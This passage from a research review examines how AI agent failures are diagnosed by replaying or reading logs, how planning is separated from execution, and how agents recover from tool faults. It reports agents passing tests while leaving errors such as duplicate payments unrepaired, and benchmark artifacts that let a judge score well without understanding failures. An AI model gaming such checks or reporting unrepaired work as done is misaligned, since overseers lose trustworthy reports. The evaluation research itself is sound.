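Shah describes replay with a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each one depends on earlier ones and on chance. At step k, the agent's state s_k consists of its instructions, its tools and its history so far. The agent samples an action a_k from the language model and receives a result o_k. A scoring function rates the finished run from 0 to 1. To intervene, the evaluator sets one variable by hand and lets the rest follow. The evaluator can force another action, replace a tool's result,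 edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on.

Shah's main method of attribution keeps everything before step k, has the same agent decide again at k many times without forcing a particular choice, and counts how often the run still ends badly. This can make a step seem responsible for a failure it didn't cause. Suppose a refund agent greets the customer, makes a refund decision that is wrong 40% of the time, and then carries it out. In the recorded run, the decision was wrong. Rerunning from the last step keeps that decision, so all the new runs end badly. Rerunning from the decision lowers the share of bad outcomes to 40%. Rerunning from the greeting lowers it by the same amount, because the agent then makes the refund decision again.

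To handle this, Shah picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference. In the example, that is the refund decision. Rerunning the agent with the original step unchanged solves the problem more directly. If the evaluator keeps the original greeting and lets the agent continue, 40% of runs end badly, the same as with a new greeting, so the greeting has no effect. With the original refund decision kept, 100% end badly, which is 60 percentage points more than with a new decision.

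Letting the agent decide again exposes only the mistakes it makes some of the time. If the agent misreads a refund policy every time, its new decisions will be as bad as the old one, and no step will seem responsible. The evaluator then has to supply a better action.

Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it. Runs that keep both original mistakes always fail. The failure rate falls to 30% if the agent redoes one of the steps and to 9% if it redoes both. The separate effects of redoing each step therefore add up to 140 points, 70 for each, although redoing both lowers the rate by only 91.

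Shah divides the 91 points using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages what each step contributes over all the orders in which the evaluator could restore the original steps. Restoring one mistake raises the failure rate from 9% to 30% if the other is absent, and from 30% to 100% if the other is present. The average of these increases, 21 and 70 points, is 45.5, so Shah assigns each step half of the 91 points. Shah's estimates from simulated runs were 44 and 45 points, with about zero for an irrelevant third step.

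These checks used small artificial models into which Shah had built a known answer. A method that fails such a test can't be trusted, but we learn little from a pass about how the estimates behave over 200 steps of a real agent's work. Shah's demonstrations also used simulated tools and excluded real tools with side effects.

### When a model predicts the replay

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) changed individual steps in 1,299 failed runs on school mathematics, programming, web questions and medical browsing. For each step, a language model proposed three small corrections. The step counted as responsible if any of them turned the failure into a success, and the system kept the successful correction closest to the original wording. The system repaired 555 of the runs, or 42.7%.

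CausalFlow reran the later steps only for the programming tasks. For the other tasks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, it predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. In programming, where tests checked the results, a method that rewrites the whole answer repaired 80.3% of its failures, while CausalFlow repaired 41.2% with smaller edits. The paper reports 523 passes and 488 failures for the programming tasks, a total of 1,011, but there were only 947 problems.

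In mathematics, CausalFlow's repairs only recovered the accuracy it had lost by requiring agents to log their steps in a fixed format. These agents solved 75.0% of the problems before repair and 88.1% after, the same as a plain model.

Canale and Soulis point out that CausalFlow and similar methods don't compare each change with unchanged runs from the same step. Counting the best of three attempts makes this omission more serious. If each useless correction had a 10% chance of being followed by success, trying three would wrongly identify a step as the cause of the failure about 27% of the time.

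### Finding the step by reading

Reading a log takes much less computation than replaying it, since a language model acting as judge can name a step in a single call. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this on failed multi-agent runs in which people marked the agent and the step at fault. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists the benchmark's original step accuracies as 25.5% and 8.8% on two sets of runs, and the best later results as 52% and 28%. *AgenTracer* (2026), which trains a small model for this task, reports that general reasoning models mostly score below 10%.

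*Who&When Pro* (2026) replaces human judgments with planted errors. Its makers replay a successful run exactly up to some step and then insert an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failures with a known faulty step. Both benchmarks are fixed banks, because every judge receives the same logs.

However, planted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of runs, from an agent that plays text games, the steps after the inserted error contain no written reasoning. Picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, so a judge could score well on these runs without understanding the failure.

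Naagarajan and Streif found an even simpler shortcut, which is to always name the last step. On three sets of failed customer-service runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, this was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In most of these runs, the agent had stopped too early or transferred the customer to a person, and that step was labeled as the failure.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed the database changes to count how many failures had a point of no return, the agent's first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right records. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one. In those failures, naming the last step was about as accurate as guessing at random. The share of failures with a point of no return varied greatly with the agent and the task, from none of one agent's airline failures to 87.4% of another's on telephone support tasks in τ²-Bench.

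A judge can also score lower because it defines the failing step differently from the people who labeled the data. GPT-4o did worse than the last-step rule partly because it tended to choose an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif told a Mistral model to choose the give-up point for such failures, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. People don't always agree on the step either. In Luan and colleagues' data, three trained annotators looked for the earliest step worth changing, and all three chose the same one in 73.9% of the failures.

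### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

ReplayRCA tests a model's diagnosis by rerunning the agent, so it doesn't need a label for the step that caused the failure. Canale and Soulis gave 13 language models the logs of 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, which averaged 66 steps. Each model chose one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent then continued from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its own action, and the model's score was the difference in success rates. The system removed or shortened free text in the replacement so that a model couldn't send the agent the solution in a message.

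The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and the lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3. With only 62 failures, none of the differences between models was reliable after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when it could reason for longer.

The last-step shortcut didn't carry over. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it chose the step itself and 28.1 when it had to change the last one. Agreement with the other models didn't reliably predict successful repairs either. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, but came eighth in repairs. These results come from one simulated environment, and a single small agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

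Knowing that a run has failed makes the diagnosis easier for some models. Canale and Soulis also had five models, four of them from the first experiment, watch runs in progress, with one chance to replace an irreversible action. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement fell from 45.2 points when it knew the run had failed to 30.6 when it watched the run in progress. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

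Luan and colleagues also tried repairing runs in progress. A judge stopped the system at the first step that looked suspicious enough, and the system restarted from just before that step with an instruction about the apparent problem. A single restart of this kind repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for a restart at a random step and 1.3% for one at the last step. The random-step and last-step restarts didn't include an instruction, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of a good instruction. Giving the same instruction at random steps would help separate the two.

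### What a replay has to restore

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that logs alone can't support claims about causes, because a feature of failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. For example, MAST, a widely used classification of agent failures, lists poor checking of results as a type of failure, but its creators found that this was frequent in successful runs too. To support a claim that an earlier error in an agent's history caused its failure, Pakhomov and Nijkamp want an experiment that freezes the run, changes only the history the agent sees, and then continues the run. They would also accept a method that uses fewer resources if its users had validated it on a representative set of such experiments.

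An evaluator can correct an error in the history, insert one, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or present the same text as coming from another source. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 points more likely to explicitly correct a false statement when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning.

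If an error has changed the application as well as the history, the evaluator has to restart the run from a point before the error to measure its full effect. In the expense run, that point is before the agent entered the date. Correcting the date only in the transcript would leave the wrong date in the accounting program, so the agent would continue from a history that contradicts the records.

A checkpoint can look complete but omit information that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program in place of a language model and restored saved states in which tools failed at random. Five copies restored from each of 24 states behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The checkpoints didn't include the position in the random number sequence that determined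 when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies with one another would have missed the fault, and so would comparing final results, which were the same in all 24 states.

A comparison between changed and unchanged runs is still valid if both start from the same restored copy, but it may not apply to the original failure if that copy differs from the original state. ReplayRCA guards against this by re-executing every recorded action and checking that each result matches the original exactly, which is feasible because its simulated shop has no randomness. Exact replay is harder on real websites. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia accepted a request in the original run but refused it during the replay. Real emails and payments can't be undone, so evaluators need copies of the applications that they can reset.

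Replays also cost money. At the average of $48.40 per run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 40 full-length continuations would cost about $1,900 for one suspected step, or roughly half that if they began halfway through. Few evaluators could afford to test every step of a long run. A search that repeatedly halves the trajectory would need fewer tests, but it depends on the chance of success only falling as the run goes on. The refund task in ReplayRCA, where successes went from 0 out of 5 to 3 and then to 1, suggests this may not hold. Reading the log is a more practical way to choose a few steps to replay, though it is unreliable by itself.

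### Failures with several repairs

The search for a single responsible step can fail when the run needs two corrections. If the expense agent enters the wrong date and separately pays the wrong amount, correcting only one error still leaves a failed task, so an evaluator who changes one step at a time won't identify either as a cause. In other failures, changing either of two steps is enough to make the task succeed, so the evaluator will identify both as causes.

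In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) look for all the minimal repairs, which are sets of changes that fix the failure only if every change in the set is made. Their method replaces messages between agents with correct versions and reruns the steps that follow. It tries single messages first and then pairs, skipping any pair that contains a message whose correction is enough by itself. It also skips messages that could not have influenced the final result, and pairs whose effects never meet. Shapley values don't distinguish a task that needs both of two repairs from one that needs only either of them, because two equally important steps receive equal shares in both cases.

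On 90 artificial cases, the method found every minimal repair of up to two messages with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for trying all single messages and pairs. It succeeded on 24 small arithmetic tasks with real language models, where replaying single messages found none of the repairs that needed two changes. But the experimenters supplied the correct messages, and the method can't handle pairs in which one message influences the other. It also needs a complete map of which messages influence which. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the connections in that map, the share of cases with a complete answer fell from 100% to 55%.

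When several repairs work, the best choice depends on what the developer wants. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy could also improve its decisions in between, but it may still misapply the policy. Correcting the amount at step 40 is more direct, but leaves any other errors caused by not reading the policy. In ReplayRCA, repairs that made the agent read something it had skipped raised success by 41.1 points on average, and repairs that redid the faulty operation raised it by 46.5. However, the two kinds of repair were often used on different failures.

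## What can adaptive tests show about planning?

An agent that issues the wrong refund without reading the policy may never have planned to read it, or may have planned to and then skipped the step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In the expense run from SaaS-Bench, deciding to approve the claim before paying it is planning, and typing the date on the bill is execution.

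A log often doesn't show whether planning or execution went wrong. The agent in that run marked the bill as complete without re-reading the date, and its actions look the same whether it forgot a planned check or never planned one. To tell planning failures from execution failures, an evaluator has to change the task and see how the results change.

### Long tasks can fail without bad planning

Suppose an agent has a perfect plan and carries out each step correctly 98% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the task and the steps are independent, its chance of completing t steps is 0.98^t, which is about 67% for 20 steps and 36% for 50. With 99% reliability per step, the chance for 50 steps is about 61%. Two agents with the same plan can therefore differ by about 24 percentage points on a 50-step task, and an evaluator who sees only the pass rates might wrongly conclude that one plans better.

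Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to find the longest task an agent can complete at a given success rate. If p is the reliability per step and s is the success rate, the length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, the length is about 34 steps at 98% reliability, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

Real agents depart from these assumptions. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes does better than the formula predicts. Reliability can also vary between tasks. If an agent never errs in half of its tasks and is 96% reliable per step in the other half, its average reliability is still 98%, but it completes about 56% of 50-step tasks instead of the predicted 36%. An agent does worse than the formula predicts if one mistake makes the next more likely.

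### Giving the model the plan

Sinha and colleagues measured execution with a task that needs almost no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, it receives one or more of these words, looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the total. The words serve as the plan because they determine what to look up next, and the dictionary provides the knowledge the model needs. The researchers could vary the number of turns and the number of words per turn separately.

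In the first experiment, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to look up its value and add it to a running total, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or add two numbers, so the main difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing both.

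To test whether mistakes lead to more mistakes, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong. They then measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so assuming constant reliability per step would overestimate their performance after a mistake. Smaller models lost accuracy even with a correct history, which suggests that the length of the text also caused errors.

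Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain why.

The effect is harder to measure in ordinary agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues used another team's notes on failed runs to estimate that failures resembling this effect made up about 20% of those on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator). Because these estimates come from reading notes, they don't establish that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

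Another test gave reasoning models all the words in one turn and measured the longest list they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models could not handle more than six. These models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, so the figures don't describe current systems. The long lists may also reintroduce some planning, because a model adding 2,000 words has to choose how to group them and when to check its work.

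The results also depended on how the experimenters divided the words into turns. With the same total number of words, Qwen3-32B did worse when it received them over many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with a medium number of words per turn. An evaluator who shortens a task therefore has to decide whether to reduce the number of turns or the work in each one.

### Making realistic tasks longer

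Adding numbers involves few of the choices that agents face in practical tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks on websites, in operating systems, in databases and with simulated robot arms. It lengthens them either by adding steps that the agent can't skip, such as checking permissions before changing a file, or by joining independent tasks into one, such as asking for both customers' opinions of a brush and the totals of two orders.

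Wang, Bai and colleagues collected 3,132 trajectories from agents built on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both released in 2025. The agents succeeded in 36.3% of them, and their success rate fell sharply in all four domains as tasks grew longer. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded on 92.6% of the shortest tasks and on 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% of successively longer ones.

This drop is too steep to come only from joining independent tasks of equal difficulty. If the agent completed each task 92.6% of the time, it would complete two together 86% of the time, three 79% and four 74%. The added tasks may have been harder or interfered with one another. In one example, the agent tried to pick up a second cube with an arm still holding the first. This is a planning error, because the agent's plan left out the step of putting the first cube down.

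Task selection may also have exaggerated the fall in success on websites and in operating systems. The experimenters started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in an initial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so GPT-5-mini would fail some of the tasks on another attempt even at their original length.

A language model acting as judge then assigned the 1,995 failures to seven categories. It labelled 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures as planning errors and 18.3% as memory limitations. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 46.5% and 2.2%, and another 32.5% were problems with the environment, such as not noticing that a command had failed. By domain, planning errors made up 94.9% of failures with the robot arms, 79.3% in databases, 74.9% on websites and 36.7% in operating systems.

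Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their figures divide failures only by domain and model, so they can't show a change with task length. They also describe forgetting earlier instructions as a dominant problem, but in their totals, forgetting and false assumptions together caused only about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

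The label "planning error" also covers a wrong action taken under a sound plan, such as a command with an incorrect option, which Sinha and colleagues would call an execution error. With the robot arms, the model writes out every movement and its coordinates before the simulator carries them out, so nearly any mistake the model makes is part of the plan. This may explain why the share of planning errors is so high.

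The evidence for the judge's accuracy is limited. On 40 trajectories, its labels agreed with one person's at a kappa of 0.84, while two people agreed with each other at only 0.61. The judge may have learned one person's interpretation of the categories rather than found the true causes. With so few trajectories, the 95% interval around 0.61 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The paper also names its models inconsistently, since one caption attributes the same failure counts to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

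### Agents that depart from their own plans

An agent can also write a good plan and then not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The agents wrote a plan before starting household tasks in ALFWorld, web tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena, or software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The plan was in their instructions as they worked, choosing one action at a time and looking at the result. A program checked whether they carried out all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

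Depending on the model, agents kept to the plan in 42% to 68% of runs on WebArena, but in only 12% to 45% on the other three benchmarks. (The paper's abstract puts the lower end at 22%, but its detailed results include 12.1% for Gemma on software repairs.)

Agents kept to longer plans less often, but this would happen even if they were equally likely to follow every step. On Mind2Web, the Qwen agent kept to 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, which corresponds to following each step about 77% of the time. At that rate, it would keep to about 19% of plans with six or seven steps and 10% of those with eight to ten. The actual figures were 17.9% and 8.6%. On ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts 23% and 13%, but the actual figures were 9.5% and 1.2%. Either the agent followed each step less reliably in longer ALFWorld plans, or those plans belonged to harder tasks.

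Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, since an agent may find that a step is unnecessary. Departures are also hard to judge. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's verdicts agreed with those of two people at kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, and the two people agreed with each other at only 0.35, so the exact shares are uncertain.

A written plan alone changed success rates very little. For the DeepSeek agent, it raised success on ALFWorld from 44% to 48% and lowered it on software repairs from 38.4% to 36.0%. When the scaffold divided the ALFWorld task into subgoals and gave them to the agent in order, the agent succeeded 84% of the time. A scaffold that tried several plans and kept the run a judge rated most promising reached 92%, but it also had more attempts. When Oota and colleagues gave ordinary agents three attempts and used the same judge to pick the best, the scaffold still led by 12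 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld, depending on the model.

Reading a plan is a poor way to predict whether the agent will succeed. A language model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between these scores and success never exceeded 0.18. Average scores for most kinds of plan were between 2.4 and 2.9, which left little room for a strong correlation.

Agents also showed no reliable skill in choosing the right kind of plan for a task. When Oota and colleagues shuffled an agent's choices among the tasks, the expected success rate stayed about the same. But there may have been little to gain from choosing well, because repeated attempts with the single best kind of plan did about as well as one attempt with each of the four kinds.

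### An adaptive sequence for planning

With one exception, these three studies set their conditions in advance, so they were not adaptive. Sinha and colleagues' search for the longest list used each result to choose the next length, but it measured execution rather than planning. An examiner could combine the studies' methods into an adaptive test of planning. The sequence below is an inference from their results, and none of the studies tested it.

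Suppose an agent has to process eight expense claims from one travel budget, and the task takes about 50 actions. The software accepts these actions only in certain orders, which the instructions state. The agent must record an exchange rate before entering a foreign claim, add money to the budget before approving the largest claim, and approve that claim last because approving it locks the budget. The agent completes the task in only four of 20 runs.

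The examiner then gives the agent a correct plan, taken from a successful run, and has it attempt the same task 20 more times. The plan lists the steps in order but leaves out the amounts and dates.

If the agent still fails when given the plan, it may have ignored it, as many agents did in Oota and colleagues' study. The examiner can check this by having the scaffold give the agent one step at a time. If that doesn't help, the examiner can try a shorter task with three claims and 20 actions, again providing the plan.

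An agent that is equally reliable at every step will still pass shorter tasks more often, so a higher pass rate on the shorter task doesn't by itself show that length makes the agent less reliable. With 98% reliability per step, it would complete 36% of 50-step tasks and 67% of 20-step tasks. Suppose instead that the agent completes 36% of the 50-step tasks but 95% of the 20-step ones. A 95% pass rate at 20 steps implies a reliability of about 99.7% per step, which would give 88% at 50 steps. The much lower actual result would suggest that each step becomes less reliable in longer tasks, perhaps because of earlier errors or the amount of text. Restarting from a checkpoint with a corrected history, as in the replay of single steps, could help separate these two causes.

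If the agent passes the original task when given the plan, the examiner removes the plan and varies one planning demand, such as the number of rules about the order of actions. In an easier version, the software accepts the same actions in any order. The results might look like this hypothetical example.

| Rules about order | Help given | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 4 |
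| Three | Ordered plan | 17 |
| Three | The same steps in shuffled order | 6 |
| None | None | 17 |
| None | Ordered plan | 18 |

The plan helps a lot when order matters and hardly at all when it doesn't. This is good evidence that the agent has trouble working out the order. The examiner could next try one or two rules to find where the trouble begins.

The shuffled list is necessary because a plan gives the agent more than the order of the steps. It also tells the agent about steps it might not have known were necessary and reduces the need to explore, which leaves fewer chances to make a mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can take in at once and from whether information remains available later. A written plan helps with the last of these even if the agent is good at planning, because the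 agent can look up the remaining steps instead of remembering them. If the shuffled list had helped as much as the ordered plan, missing knowledge or poor memory would have been a more likely explanation than trouble with order.

Each result supports a limited conclusion.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone, passes with the plan | The agent can carry out the steps | Whether it lacked the order, the knowledge or a reminder |
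| Passes with the ordered plan, fails with the shuffled list | The agent has trouble with the order | Whether it has the same trouble in other kinds of work |
| Fails the long task and passes the short one, both with the plan | The agent has trouble carrying out long tasks | Whether it could plan the long task itself |
| Fails even the short task with the plan | A particular action, missing knowledge or a faulty task is to blame | How well the agent plans |
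| Does worse with more rules, but only without the plan | The added rules make planning harder for the agent | How it handles other demands, such as changing a plan after a surprise |

An adaptive sequence can save many runs. Testing every combination of three task lengths and three numbers of rules, each with and without a plan, would take 18 conditions, or 360 runs at 20 per condition. The five conditions in the invented results take 100 runs, but the examiner would have no results for the conditions it skipped.

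An agent that fails with a supplied plan may be bad at planning as well as execution. To test its planning separately, the examiner can ask for a complete plan and have a reliable program carry it out, much as the simulator does for HORIZON's robot arms. The verifier should then judge the final result instead of comparing the plan with a reference answer, because a task may have several correct plans. This method works only when the agent can know everything it needs in advance. If it has to open a claim to find out which approval to request, planning and execution can't be fully separated.

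## What can adaptive tests show about recovery from errors?

Agents often finish a task despite making a mistake. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, 610 of them successful. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. A pass rate counts these runs the same as the 29% that had no visible mistake.

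If an agent makes a serious error in a share e of its runs and recovers from a share r of those errors, its pass rate is 1 − e(1 − r). An agent that errs in 20% of its runs and never recovers passes 80% of them, and so does an agent that errs in 80% of its runs and recovers three times out of four. If a software update then leads both agents into an error in every run and their recovery rates stay the same, the first agent's pass rate drops to zero and the second's only to 75%.

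### Five stages

To recover, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the error, choose a remedy, carry it out without doing new damage, and keep the correction until the end of the run. In the expense run from SaaS-Bench, the agent got through the first three stages but failed to carry out the remedy.

An agent can pass a task without repairing its earlier error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents just after an error in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. The agents passed the task's own tests in 84 runs, but in 40 of those runs the original error remained, in some cases a duplicate payment.

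*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) scores some of the stages of recovery separately. Each of its 10,626 test cases, some from real runs and some with planted errors, contains a partly completed plan in which something has gone wrong. The model has to explain the problem and write a revised plan. On cases where the error had just occurred, GPT-5 nano eventually completed 89.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 94.8%. Their scores for the quality of the revised plan were much further apart, at 25 and 55 out of 100. Low scores don't always mean failed repairs, since the scoring also penalises unnecessary changes and slow solutions. Diagnosis is scored from the model's written explanation, so a model that fixes an error without explaining it loses points.

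### Breaking a tool on purpose

Evaluators can test recovery by injecting a fault, which means deliberately making a tool fail. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Tools Fail*, using 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, such as temperature converters and flight-booking services. The tool either reports an error or returns a plausible but wrong result, and the fault lasts either for one call or for the rest of the run. The researchers fixed the type and place of each fault in advance. Where several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

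They measured how often agents completed the task, how often they recovered and how much the recovery cost. The recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault in which the agent responded in a valid way, by retrying, using another route or stopping when the task had become impossible. It doesn't depend on whether the agent completed the task. For a single run, the recovery cost is

1 − S × c\*/max(c, c\*),

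where S is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, c is the number of tool calls the agent made from the fault onwards, and c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. An agent that completes the task in eight calls when four would do has a cost of 0.5, and any failure has a cost of 1. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that the agent always succeeds but takes twice as many calls as necessary, or that it recovers perfectly half the time and fails otherwise.

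The table shows the average recovery rates of nine models whose instructions warned them that tools might fail.

| Fault | Lasts for one call | Lasts for the rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports an error | 81% | 38% |
| The tool returns a plausible wrong result | 28% | 18% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when all tools worked, 49% when one call returned an error message and 6% when one call returned a wrong result. With the warning, it completed 28% when one call returned a wrong result. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 7% to 43% in the same condition, but MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve. The warning also described ways to recover, so the gains could come from closer scrutiny of tool results or from the recovery advice.

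In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), reported and silent faults differ in how often agents notice them. Kraishan injected one fault per run into 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which agents fulfil a series of requests by calling functions in simulated programs. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter or silently returned a wrong value. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with a reported fault and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked correctly, so some apparent detections of silent faults were probably false alarms.

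To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the records at the end of each run with those from a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. This avoids blaming the fault when a model couldn't have done the task anyway. But even two fault-free runs ended with the same records only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a rejected parameter or a silent wrong value matched a fault-free run 59% to 60% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. An evaluator who assumed that fault-free runs always match would have concluded that each of the other three faults ruined about 40% of the runs.

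The comparison also misses some of the harm from silent faults. The fault changed only the value the agent received, not the stored records, so an agent that reported a wrong balance to the user could still finish with the right records and count as recovered.

Reasoning models mentioned a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without extended reasoning, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Some reasoning models may have noticed the problem without mentioning it, which would explain why they changed their next action more often.

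In a separate test with two Claude models, Kraishan added an instruction to check every tool result. The instruction didn't help them detect silent faults (60.6% without it and 59.6% with it). Zhu and colleagues used a more specific warning, but their tasks, models and measures also differed, so the two results don't show which kind of instruction works better.

### Starting from an agent's own mistake

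An injected fault comes from a tool and can occur even when the agent understands the task correctly. But many errors start with the agent, and the software gives no sign of them. For example, if an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports success.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs from six agents on long desktop tasks. The researchers compared each run with the correct values at every stage to find the mistake that had caused the failure, and experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The researchers restored the run at preset points from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake and let the same agent continue without telling it that anything was wrong. A language model judged whether the agent recognised a problem in the earlier work. The table shows the results for the strongest agent, GPT 5.5.

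| Steps after the mistake | Starting points for all six agents | GPT 5.5 noticed a problem | GPT 5.5 completed the task in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 602 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 443 | 26.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 373 | 32.3% | 20.9% |
| 15 | 328 | 28.6% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 273 | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| 25 | 231 | 21.0% | 18.9% |

The highest completion rate for any agent at any delay was 25.5%. Noticing a problem helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent noticed a problem and 12.2% in the other runs. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 44% of the errors after a delay of five steps but completed none of those tasks. The judge considered only the agent's first three pieces of reasoning after the restart, so some of the other runs may have succeeded because the agent noticed the problem later.

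Agents that completed more tasks from a clean start weren't always better at noticing their own errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a set of ordinary desktop tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of its errors, while OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% of the tasks and noticed up to 26.1% of its errors.

Hu and colleagues suggest that, over time, the consequences of a mistake become easier to see but its cause becomes harder to find. The agents keep only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps they no longer have the one that shows the original mistake. Between 20 and 25 steps, GPT 5.5 did notice more errors and complete fewer tasks.

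However, the errors also differ between delays. The researchers included a starting point only if the original run had lasted that long and the error hadn't become obvious earlier. The starting points at 25 steps therefore come only from errors that stayed hidden that long, and these may be harder to repair at any delay. Comparing the same errors at every delay would avoid this problem.

### How much help does an agent need?

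Dokme and colleagues varied the help instead of the delay. They saved 129 checkpoints just after errors ten models made in AppWorld, the Berkeley function-calling tasks and the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. Twelve models then continued from these checkpoints, although two skipped AppWorld. Each model tried every checkpoint once at each of four preset levels of help: no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan. The plan also described what the action had changed, how to undo it if the researchers knew a way, and when to involve the user.

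| Environment | Runs per level of help | Corrected with no help | Corrected with a notice | Corrected with the location | Corrected with a plan | Complete recoveries with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 455 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 54 | 17 |
| Function calling | 444 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 72 | 37 |
| AppWorld | 538 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 25 | 18 |

A recovery counted as complete if the agent corrected the error, left protected data intact and finished the task. In customer service, the agent also had to follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error.

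Before testing the models, Dokme and colleagues found a working repair for 57 of the 129 errors in the table and proved from the software's code that 15 were impossible to fix. On the function-calling errors with a known repair, the plan raised corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs. Only 37 of those 70 were complete recoveries, because in the other 33 the agent didn't finish the task.

In customer service, eleven of the twelve models corrected none of the errors until they received a plan. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol, which corrected 24% without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the error's location and 42% with a plan.

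The models also failed at different stages. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of its customer-service runs but never corrected it. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the customer-service errors but never fulfilled the customer's request. It might have failed the rest of the task even without the error, so measuring recovery alone also requires runs that start from the corrected state.

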